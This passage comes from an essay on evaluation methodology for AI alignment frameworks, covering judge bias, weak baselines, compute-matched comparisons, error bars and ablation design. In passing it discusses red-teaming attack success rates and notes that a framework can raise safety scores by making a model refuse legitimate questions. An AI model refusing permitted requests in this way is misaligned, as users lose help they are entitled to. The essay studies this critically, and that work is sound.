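Harmlessness scores often come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare these rates when they shouldn't.

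Chouldechova and colleagues examined a case in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for a rival. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their method and counted a success if the best one worked, but generated only one response per request with the rival. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one unaltered to a Llama 2 model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

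The same study shows why readers should look at the prompts. One of its supposedly harmful prompts asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that were plainly allowed. A framework that made a model refuse all ten would improve the model's safety score, partly by making it refuse legitimate questions.

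### People and models as judges

A human or automated rater has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the rater's freedom in making this decision "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. Two raters can both follow these principles and still disagree. One who puts referral first may prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor, while one who puts reducing anxiety first may prefer an answer that recommends sleep.

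Courts face the same difficulty, but their decisions develop case by case, which leaves room for review and correction. A rater usually just picks an answer, and a model trained on such choices can repeat them in millions of conversations. In two datasets of human preferences about safety, Buyl and colleagues found that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exercised discretion quite differently from people. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason to check any model that replaces human raters, since the replacement may change which principle takes priority when two conflict.

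Overall accuracy is not a sufficient check. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems. Attacks succeed on both systems exactly half the time, yet the judge reports average success rates of 0.46 and 0.60. The reason is that it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. These counts, for 100 attacks on each system, reproduce their figures:

| | System A | System B |
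|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge catches | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A framework can easily change how often the judge makes mistakes. For example, an output filter may replace a bad answer with a stock apology, and preference fine-tuning may change the tone and length of an assistant's answers. If the judge misreads apologies less often than ordinary answers, the framework's score will change even where its safety does not. Authors should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings separately for the baseline and for the system with the framework.

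Desai and colleagues found signs that judges influence scores more generally. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, shared use of a model as judge was a better predictor of similar rankings than a shared subject. Judge-scored benchmarks also ask for free-text answers, so the answer format may explain some of the similarity. Either way, agreement between two judge-scored benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears.

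### EthicMind's ratings

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how these problems combine. It presents a framework for chatbots in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations. At each turn, the model assesses the ethical risk and the user's emotion, plans a strategy, then writes a reply. The test set contained 298 conversations, about 50 in each of six categories, ranging from serious illegal conduct to harmless chat.

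GPT-4o rated every system from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement. The overall score works out to the average of the four, so tone counts as much as ethical guidance. When GPT-4o also wrote the replies, EthicMind raised the overall score from 7.60 to 7.90. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave lower scores but a similar increase, from 6.88 to 7.22.

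GPT-4o thus judged its own replies, and it had also sorted the conversations into categories. Models sometimes rate their own writing more highly, but that can't easily explain this gain, because GPT-4o wrote the replies both with and without EthicMind. The wording of the prompts is more troubling, because EthicMind instructs the model to be warm and to mention details from the user's latest message, and the judges were instructed to give high marks for warmth and for attention to the user's details. The baseline's instructions ask for empathy but not for details. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving one system more of the marking criteria. The second judge used the same criteria, so it can't rule this out. Deng and colleagues deserve credit for printing all these prompts, which made the overlap visible.

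GPT-4o gave Llama-2-7b-chat, an old, small model without the framework, 7.24 for ethical guidance, which was higher than two of the three versions of EthicMind (6.67 and 7.03). This is hard to explain if the ratings measure ethical guidance well. Llama-2's replies were about twice as long as theirs, so GPT-4o may have scored longer or more moralising replies higher, though Llama-2 may have given better guidance.

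The human comparison adds valuable evidence that people tend to prefer the framework's conversations, because it doesn't depend on ratings from a model. Three people compared conversations without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred EthicMind to plain GPT-4o in 70% of cases and the reverse in 20%, with the rest tied. For Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the three models that Deng and colleagues tested with EthicMind, the figures were 53% and 40%. Agreement among the raters was moderate (a kappa between 0.42 and 0.47).

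But the raters gave only an overall preference, not separate scores for ethical guidance and empathy, so their votes can't show whether GPT-4o rated either accurately. The size of the gains in GPT-4o's scores also doesn't match the raters' preferences well. GPT-4o gave EthicMind a slightly larger gain on Llama-3-8B (0.17) than on the bigger Llama-3.3-70B (0.14), while the raters preferred it far more clearly on the bigger model, by 68% to 25%.

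The mix of conversations also affects the result. On Llama-3-8B, EthicMind raised the score for serious illegal conduct by 0.57 but lowered it for harmless chat by 0.26. The average gain across the five risky categories was 0.25. If half or more of a chatbot's conversations were harmless, as seems likely for most products, the framework would lower this model's average score. Scores for harmless chat rose with the two larger models.

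The ratings also can't show whether the guidance helped anyone, because the "users" were a program that reworded lines from existing conversations while keeping their original intent. In one example, a user wants to report a former stepdaughter to the police out of frustration, and still insists on it at the end whichever chatbot is replying, because the user does so in the original script. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automatic ratings only approximate human judgement. Testing whether EthicMind helps people make better decisions would require real users.

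### Averages and weights

The invented paper's score is also an average. Its appendix gives the three parts:

| Part of the score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Harmlessness | 0.70 | 0.97 | +0.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | +0.13 |

The assistant became less helpful, which the headline number concealed. How much that matters depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight on helpfulness, and split the remainder equally between fairness and harmlessness. The average of those two parts was 0.65 before and 0.885 after, so the scores are:

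- Before: 0.65(1 − *w*) + 0.83*w* = 0.65 + 0.18*w*
- After: 0.885(1 − *w*) + 0.75*w* = 0.885 − 0.135*w*

The two scores are equal when 0.235 = 0.315*w*, or *w* ≈ 0.75. Above that weight, the baseline scores higher. At *w* = 0.8, for example, the score falls from 0.794 for the baseline to 0.777.

Few people would give helpfulness three-quarters of the weight, so the claim that the score went up is fairly safe. The size of the increase is less certain. With half the weight on helpfulness, the score rises from 0.74 to 0.82, a gain of 0.08 instead of 0.13.

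More seriously, an average lets a high score on one component offset a failure on another. An assistant that sent every claimant the same sentence, "A caseworker will contact you," might score 1 for fairness, 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness. Its average would be 0.67, close to the baseline's 0.71, even though it would help no one. The output filter could make the real assistant more like this one if the authors count a blocked draft as harmless.

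A caseworker needs drafts that are fair, harmless and helpful. If each part of the score is the share of the 500 drafts that passed one test, then 375 drafts were helpful after the framework was applied, and at most 375 can have passed all three tests. The score of 0.84 therefore cannot mean that 420 drafts were acceptable. At the other extreme, if no draft failed more than one test, the 100 unfair, 15 harmful and 125 unhelpful drafts would leave 260 acceptable ones. The same reasoning gives between 65 and 300 acceptable drafts before the framework. The number could therefore have risen from 65 to 375 or fallen from 300 to 260. Counting the drafts that passed all three tests before and after would show whether it rose or fell.

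Composite scores can be useful. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Bean and colleagues accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate, but they also advise measuring each part separately. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

### What a paper must state about its score

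Vishwarupe and colleagues, who proposed the claim inventory, list what a reader needs in order to evaluate a harmlessness result: the prompts, the judging procedure, the version of the model and the scoring rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a good starting point, but an alignment score needs more. A framework paper should state:

- how it defines alignment and each part of it, including what it leaves out;
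- which test items it used, where they came from, how many tries each system got, and how the mix compares with the cases the system will meet in use;
- who or what judged the answers, with the full instructions, and whether the framework's own prompts repeat the marking scheme;
- how often human raters agreed with each other and, if a model was the judge, how often it agreed with them on each part of the score, for the baseline and the framework separately;
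- the score for each part, the weights and the reason for them, and how far the weights can change before the result reverses;
- whether the score predicts an outcome people care about, which for the benefits assistant might be how often caseworkers have to correct its drafts or claimants win their appeals.

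## Checking the baseline and the role of chance

A valid score of 0.84 is an improvement only if the system would have scored lower without the framework. The invented paper never describes the system behind its baseline score of 0.71. Even if the baseline used the same model, it may have had only a hurried one-line instruction, and the gain of 0.13 may come from the weeks the authors spent refining their own version. Some of the gain may also be due to chance.

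### Four comparisons a framework should face

Each comparison below tests a different explanation for the gain.

| Comparison | In the invented example | What a win would show |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | The same model with all five stages off | The stages do something when used together |
| Current practice | Caseworkers writing decisions as they do now | The office would gain by switching |
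| One simple component | The same model with only the output filter | The full framework adds something to its cheapest part |
| A plain system with equal resources | The same model with the same computing budget and tuning effort | The design helps, beyond the extra resources |

The last comparison matters because a framework usually uses more resources than its baseline. The invented assistant may redraft a decision several times before the filter accepts it, while the plain model writes one draft. Extra attempts and extra tuning can improve results without any framework. If the authors tried thirty versions of the framework's instructions and only one of the baseline's, part of the gain comes from the extra tuning. If caseworkers correct the framework's drafts before the scoring, they should spend as long correcting the baseline's.

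Both systems should also run in the same software. For *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built the same agent designs with three software libraries and ran each with three mid-priced models. The choice of library affected scores about as much as the choice of model. In one test of resistance to attacks, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 84.8% with one library, 60.0% with another and 93.8% with the third. Some of that spread may be chance, and Emde and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern than on single results. Still, authors who build their framework in one library and take the baseline's score from a paper that used another could report a large gain that their stages didn't cause.

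### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted how often researchers used a weak baseline in papers that applied machine learning to solving equations describing fluids. Engineers already have standard programs for solving these equations, so the main attraction of a new method is speed. Of 82 papers that compared speed or the amount of computing required, 76 claimed that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, 14 had used a strong one, and two were doubtful.

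They applied two rules. The first is that a fair comparison holds either accuracy or running time equal, because a standard program can run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Some papers broke this rule by timing a rough machine learning solution against a highly accurate standard one. The second is that the baseline must be an efficient method for the equation in question, since some standard methods are far slower than others.

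McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method outperformed the machine learning method in seven of them. One machine learning method went from 12 times faster than its baseline to at least 35 times slower. Another was still faster than its baseline, but its advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of selective reporting. Three papers mentioned a weaker baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later, which is a good reason to read a paper's tables before believing its summary. They then compared the 76 papers with 60 others that used a technique known to be slower than standard methods. Abstracts mentioned speed or computing requirements in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because the first group included only papers that compared speed or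 computing requirements. But only 12% of the second group reported the comparison anywhere, so their readers would rarely have learned that the method was slow.

The 79% figure doesn't transfer to framework papers. It covers papers in one branch of physics that claimed to outperform a baseline, and the search for them ended in April 2023. Some of the causes are specific to that field, where many machine learning researchers don't know which of the many standard methods is fastest for a given equation. No comparable count of framework papers seems to exist, and their rate could be higher or lower.

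The first rule does carry over, because an assistant can trade helpfulness for safety much as a solver trades accuracy for speed. The invented framework raised fairness and harmlessness but lowered helpfulness from 0.83 to 0.75. One extra instruction might also make the plain model more cautious. A fair test would adjust that instruction until the plain model's helpfulness was also 0.75, then compare the two systems on fairness and harmlessness.

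### Giving the plain system the same budget

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* how much extra attempts can achieve. They compared three elaborate programming agents with three very simple strategies on 164 programming problems, each with example tests. The agents run their code and then debug it, reflect on their mistakes or explore alternatives. The "retry" strategy ran the same model again, up to five times, if its code failed the tests. "Warming" did the same but made the model's answers more random with each attempt. "Escalation" began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

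Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the three agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper proposing such an agent that had used any of these three strategies as a baseline. People had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from trying again. The models in this study are now old and the problems were fairly easy. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that reflection might help with harder programming but left open whether it helps at all.

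Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, turns this concern into a general method. PACE is for multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model, or several different models, read and respond to each other's work. It suits framework papers as well, because a framework that drafts, checks and revises also uses more computation than a single answer does. The method sorts baselines into four categories:

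- **Category A:** one answer from one model.
- **Category B:** several independent answers combined without communication, for example by majority vote, with no check that the two systems used equal resources.
- **Category C:** a system without communication that works under the same limit on a named resource, such as money or the number of steps.
- **Category D:** a curve of accuracy against cost for the plain system, which shows how well it does at the multi-agent system's cost.

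The letters describe designs but don't rank them. PACE tracks six resources: the tokens (pieces of text) a model uses for thinking, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. Before they see any results, authors declare which of these they will match.

A directional rule then determines what a comparison can establish. To support a gain, the multi-agent system must beat a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. To exclude a gain, it is enough that a baseline that used no more did at least as well. Suppose the invented framework uses 10,000 tokens per draft and scores 0.84. If a plain system scores 0.81 with 12,000 tokens, the result supports a gain over that system. If it scores 0.85 with 4,000 tokens, the result excludes a gain from the framework's design. If it scores 0.81 with 4,000 tokens, the question stays open,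 because the plain system might have caught up with a larger budget. (All three verdicts assume that the differences are too large to be chance.)

Matching the number of agents isn't enough to match the budget. In a debate, each agent also has to read what the others wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

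independent answers, where *r* is the fraction of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. This assumes that agents read only the previous round's messages. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23 answers. A vote among five answers would therefore have less than a quarter of the debate's budget. If the vote wins anyway, that is strong evidence against the debate.

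### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to nine published studies. Five of them compared multi-agent systems with both a single answer and repeated sampling, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in only 123 pairs. In 53 of those (43%), the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, is a clear example. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before they saw each other's, 74.7%. Debate looks useful when compared with the single answer, but not when compared with the vote. The vote needed less computation than the debate because it used only the opening round, so by the directional rule this result excludes an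 average gain from debate.

By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main estimate, only 15 of the 53 lost advantages had been large enough to distinguish from noise. The other 38 may have been due to chance, even against the weak baseline.

The nine studies are not a fair sample of research on multi-agent systems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five without a search protocol, six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 system set-ups. The 43% is therefore evidence that the choice of baseline can reverse many results, but it doesn't measure how often this happens across the field. One case suggests that authors' comparisons can favour their own methods. Ke and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.089 for their method over the baselines they chose, and a later audit found a loss of 0.024 for the same method.

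Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Five copies of the model debated 250 exam questions over three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with fewer tokens. Given the uncertainty, debate could be slightly better or clearly worse than voting, but it is unlikely to be better by more than 3.5 percentage points. Having a model combine several answers into one scored about 7 points lower than voting. Stronger models may behave differently.

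The debaters also ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. This is a risk for frameworks that end with human review, because a caseworker might take the agents' agreement as a sign that the draft is safe to approve.

### Where communication between agents helped

The audit includes some positive results, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi groups into four cases.

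In the first case, debate and a related design beat voting by an average of 2 points at comparable cost, though the costs came from a published plot and were not matched exactly for each question. In the second, multi-agent systems led by an average of 7.7 points when the thinking budget was only 100 tokens, probably because a single model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. The single model was ahead at 500 tokens and above.

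In the third case, which most resembles a responsible AI framework, experts designed a workflow for one task. It got 96.5% right, while a vote among five answers got 57.0%. The workflow also had specialised tools and outside checks that the vote lacked, so the comparison can't show that communication between agents caused the improvement. A buyer might not care, since the workflow did the job far better, but authors who want to credit the agents would have to give the voting system the same tools and checks.

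In the fourth, several agents did better at looking up financial information, a task they can split up and work on in parallel, but worse at planning, where each step depends on the one before.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also built a test in which communication ought to help. Each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates, and each part alone pointed to the wrong one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote with almost the same token budget. But guessing would have given 25%, and a single model that saw all the evidence got 92.5%. A system can therefore beat an equal-budget baseline and still be useless, so a framework also needs to be compared with current practice and a simple alternative.

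### The plain benefits assistant with an equal budget

Suppose that a second team gives the invented paper's plain model the same computing budget and the same tuning effort as the framework. Letters can't go to a majority vote as exam answers can, so the model writes several drafts and then makes one further call to choose among them. This system scores 0.81. The original gain now splits in two:

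0.84 − 0.71 = (0.81 − 0.71) + (0.84 − 0.81) = 0.10 + 0.03.

The plain system achieved about three-quarters of the gain without the framework. The remaining 0.03 is a gain over this particular plain system, and it might shrink further if the plain system used the same budget better.

An agency may only want good drafts and not care whether they come from clever design or extra computation. If it can buy the plain system with more computation, it still needs to know about the 0.81 score. It can reasonably ignore that score if its only choice is between the framework and the system that scored 0.71. Kapoor and colleagues similarly distinguish researchers, who may prefer to hold computation equal when asking which methods improve models, from buyers, who should look at actual prices and how those prices change.

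### Putting an interval around the gain

The 0.03 may also be due to chance. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies.

Suppose that the score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.35, pooled over the two systems, and that each system drafts decisions for 500 cases. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the two averages would typically move with new cases, is

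0.35 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.022.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, or about 0.043.

| Comparison | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Framework against the original baseline | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Framework against the plain model with an equal budget | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the first gain, but the interval doesn't make up for a weak baseline. The second result is compatible with a small loss, no effect, or a gain of 0.07, so it doesn't show that the framework adds nothing. A gain of 0.07 could matter a great deal to claimants.

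The calculation above treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. If both systems drafted decisions for the same 500 cases, it is better to analyze the difference between their scores on each case. Hard cases tend to lower both scores, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. Miller (2024) described this method for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives his formula, in which the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of cases.

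In the invented example, pairing could narrow the interval for the 0.03 gain enough to exclude zero. If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.061, which still includes zero. With a correlation of 0.7, it runs from 0.006 to 0.054. Pairing would widen the interval only if cases that were hard for one system tended to be easy for the other, which is unusual. Readers can't do this calculation from two averages, so authors should publish the score for each case.

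Authors can also calculate in advance how many cases they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03, the invented study would need about 2,100 cases for each system without pairing, or about 640 shared cases with a correlation of 0.7. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this kind of calculation for comparisons of language models.

Small groups need special care. If 40 of the 500 claimants have a disability, the unpaired interval for that group extends about 0.15 either side of the gain, so a serious loss for them could go unnoticed. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard method usually understates uncertainty badly on small test sets. They recommend alternatives when there are fewer than a few hundred cases.

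Related cases cause a similar problem. If the 500 cases are five applications from each of 100 households, they contain less information than 500 separate households would, and the authors should calculate the error by household. Errors of this general kind seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. An error bar that is 50% too small has to be doubled. With that correction, the interval for the invented gain over the original baseline would still be above zero, from 0.04 to 0.22.

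NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider population, because the wider estimate adds uncertainty about which questions the benchmark happens to include. A benefits office cares about future claims, so it needs an interval that accounts for this added uncertainty. The interval calculated above does this, but it covers only claims like those in the test.

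### Repeating the runs

A model can give different answers to the same question, so the score from a single run depends partly on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this by running 12 programming-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because the software and hardware that run large models also introduce small differences.

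The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system may be due to chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports 2,160 runs, with five for each experimental condition, and attributes about 54% of the variation in scores to differences between identical runs.

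Repeated runs also show how consistent a system is. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Consistency would matter in a benefits office, where two people in the same circumstances should get the same decision.

The invented framework also needs repeated training runs, because two of its stages train the model and training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Suppose the framework's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding this to the error from the choice of cases widens the interval for the 0.03 gain to between −0.03 and 0.09. More test cases can't reduce the uncertainty from training, but averaging the scores from five training runs would cut its standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.009.

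*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, shows the risk of relying on single runs. Its most distinctive claim was based on them and failed when the researchers repeated the training. In some settings, a single run could differ from the average by more than 0.34. This kind of training is unusually noisy, and training in the invented framework might be far steadier, but readers can't tell from a paper that reports only one run.

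### Choosing which results to report

Intervals and repeated runs don't help much if authors report only their best results. Suppose a framework has no effect and its authors test it on 20 independent measures. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The authors could then base a paper on a measure that gave a false alarm without misreporting any result.

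Holm's method is a standard correction for multiple tests. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect, from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies this to every pair of models in a comparison, including pairs an author might prefer to leave out.

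No correction can account for tests that nobody recorded. Authors who try many versions of a framework and report the best one have the same problem, even if the paper contains only one comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 multi-agent designs, none of which was really better than the baseline. When the analysis didn't account for the search, it produced a false win 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% under a stricter procedure.

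Guidance on all this is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now gives fuller advice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends running several trials per question, calculating how many questions the test needs, and reporting uncertainty with every result. It advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and keep a separate set for the final test, which also guards against leakage, and to record every setting they tried, including those they discarded. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes attempts to break safeguards, but these precautions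 make just as much sense for a safety score.

The same document calls it best practice to preregister a study, which means writing down and approving the plan before collecting the data. McGreivy and Hakim suggest going further with registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. That would remove much of the temptation to look for a baseline that makes the results look good.

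A plan lets readers see where researchers changed course. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fixed the plan for the debate experiment before analysing any results, but did not register it publicly. The plan included repeating one test on two larger models. The paper discloses that those runs never took place, so readers know that that test's result depends on a single small model.

Such a plan for the invented paper would have fit on one page. It would have named the four baselines, fixed the weights in the score and the number of training runs, and made the equal-budget comparison the main result. That result would then have been a gain of 0.03, with an interval that could include zero, depending on how strongly the two systems' scores were correlated.

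## Finding out which components matter and how they interact

Beating an equal-budget baseline would show that the invented framework's design adds something, but not which stages are responsible. The paper credits fairness reweighting without evidence. An agency has practical reasons to want a better answer, because every stage costs money and some may add nothing or even undo what another does.

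### Gains that nobody has explained

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without testing them separately. Sometimes only one of the changes improves the results, but readers believe that they need all of them, and the authors appear to have done more work than they did. They cite Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of published advances in language modelling and found that the gains came from better tuning rather than the new designs. With equal tuning, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.

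Lipton and Steinhardt wrote the paper for a workshop debate, and they didn't count how often this happened or claim to give a balanced view. They also warned that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". A fall in the score after removing a component doesn't explain why the component helped. Researchers can also learn a lot without removing anything, by testing a system on altered inputs or analyzing its errors. One study that Lipton and Steinhardt praise examined a reading test based on news stories and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions. Only 2% required several, so a high score was weak evidence that a system understood a whole story.

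In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) tested how well language models plan ablations. To find ablations missing from real papers, they collected about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. They kept the reviews that contained "ablat" and used a language model to pick out those asking for a specific new ablation. This left 5,960 papers, about a quarter of the total.

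Reviewers sometimes ask for pointless experiments, so Abramovich and Chechik checked how authors responded in 50 cases where a reviewer had suggested an ablation. In 41 of them, the authors agreed and added the ablation to their reply or to a later version. This may overstate how many of the ablations were needed, since authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree with reviewers, but it does suggest that most were feasible.

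The models were much less useful than a good reviewer. The best system, which used GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations, averaged over the reviewers' task and a similar task for authors. Only a third of its suggestions matched a target. Ten doctoral students did better on the authors' task, with an F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Models were better at suggesting which component to remove than how to modify one. Their proposed modifications often only changed a component's settings, when a meaningful replacement for the component would have been more informative. Framework papers need good replacements because some of their stages are hard to remove.

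### Removing or adding one component

The usual ablation starts with the full framework and removes one component at a time. With five components, this takes six runs, including one of the full framework. Authors can also start with no components and add one at a time, which also takes six runs.

Suppose that a second team studies preference fine-tuning and the output filter in the invented framework. The team keeps the other three stages in place throughout and gets these scores:

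| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning off | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning on | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The full framework loses 0.01 without the filter and 0.02 without fine-tuning. Both components therefore look useless, but an agency that dropped both would lose 0.13. Adding them one at a time instead overstates their combined effect. Fine-tuning alone adds 0.12 and the filter alone adds 0.11, which sum to 0.23, but together they add only 0.13. This is probably because fine-tuning teaches the model not to write many of the drafts that the filter would have stopped.

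Other components may only work together. For example, a data audit might reveal that the records include few claimants with irregular wages, and reweighting might then give those cases more influence. Suppose the score stays at 0.71 with either stage alone but rises to 0.80 with both. Adding either stage alone to the baseline would show no benefit, while removing either from the pair would lower the score by 0.09. Adding up those two drops would give 0.18, twice the actual gain.

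Chance affects all of these comparisons. With 500 unpaired cases for each system, the true drop from removing the filter could be zero or as much as 0.05. A finding of "no significant drop" therefore does not show that a component is useless.

If the authors tuned the other four stages with the filter in place, those stages may work badly without it. The drop from removing the filter would then be larger than the filter's own contribution. A fairer ablation would retune the other stages after removing the filter.

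### Testing the combinations

A factorial experiment tests components in combination, as the second team did with all four combinations of fine-tuning and the filter. This allows it to calculate the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

(0.84 − 0.71) − [(0.83 − 0.71) + (0.82 − 0.71)] = 0.13 − 0.23 = −0.10.

(Some textbooks divide this by two and would report −0.05.) Four averages enter the calculation, so its standard error is larger than for a simple difference:

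0.35 × √(4/500) = 0.031.

The 95% interval runs from −0.16 to −0.04, which excludes zero.

A negative interaction can occur even when components don't interfere with each other, because each leaves less for the other to fix. Fine-tuning alone leaves 59% of the original shortfall from a perfect score (0.17 of 0.29), and the filter alone leaves 62%. If each had the same proportional effect in the presence of the other, the shortfall with both would be 0.29 × 0.59 × 0.62 = 0.106, giving a score of about 0.89 and an interaction of about −0.05. The second team's score of 0.84 is lower, which suggests real overlap, but only about half of the −0.10 interaction is evidence of it.

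A full factorial experiment on all five stages needs 2⁵ = 32 runs. Each stage is on in 16 runs and off in the other 16, and its main effect is the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups. The design uses data efficiently because every run contributes to the estimate for every stage. It can also estimate every interaction, including those among three or more stages.

The data audit, reweighting and fine-tuning all change how the developers train the model, so the experiment needs 2³ = 8 trained models. The developers can test each model with the filter and human review each on or off, which makes 32 runs. Training each model five times to average out chance would take 40 training runs. Human review is on in 16 of the 32 test runs, so caseworkers would have to review up to 8,000 drafts.

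A half fraction needs only 16 runs. One version uses every combination with an odd number of stages switched on: five with one stage, ten with three, and one with all five. These runs are enough to estimate all the main effects and pairwise interactions, as long as larger interactions are negligible. That assumption is needed because the design can't separate, for example, the interaction between fine-tuning and the filter from the three-way interaction among the audit, reweighting and human review.

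This design halves the caseworkers' reading to at most 4,000 drafts but still requires all eight trained models. It also leaves out the model with no stages, so the authors would need a seventeenth run to report the framework's total gain. The other half fraction, with an even number of stages on, includes that model but leaves out the full framework.

Cutting the experiment to eight runs would be risky because each main effect could not be separated from at least one interaction between two stages. The interaction of −0.10 could then make a useful stage look harmful.

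### Dividing the credit

Authors who want a single number for each component can use Shapley values, which divide the total gain among the components. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that component is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time.

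Two components can be added in two orders, and each component's share is its average gain across both. Fine-tuning adds 0.12 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its share is 0.07. The filter adds 0.11 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second, so its share is 0.06. The shares add up to the total gain of 0.13.

For *n* components, let *v*(*S*) be the score with only the components in the set *S* switched on. The share of component *i* is

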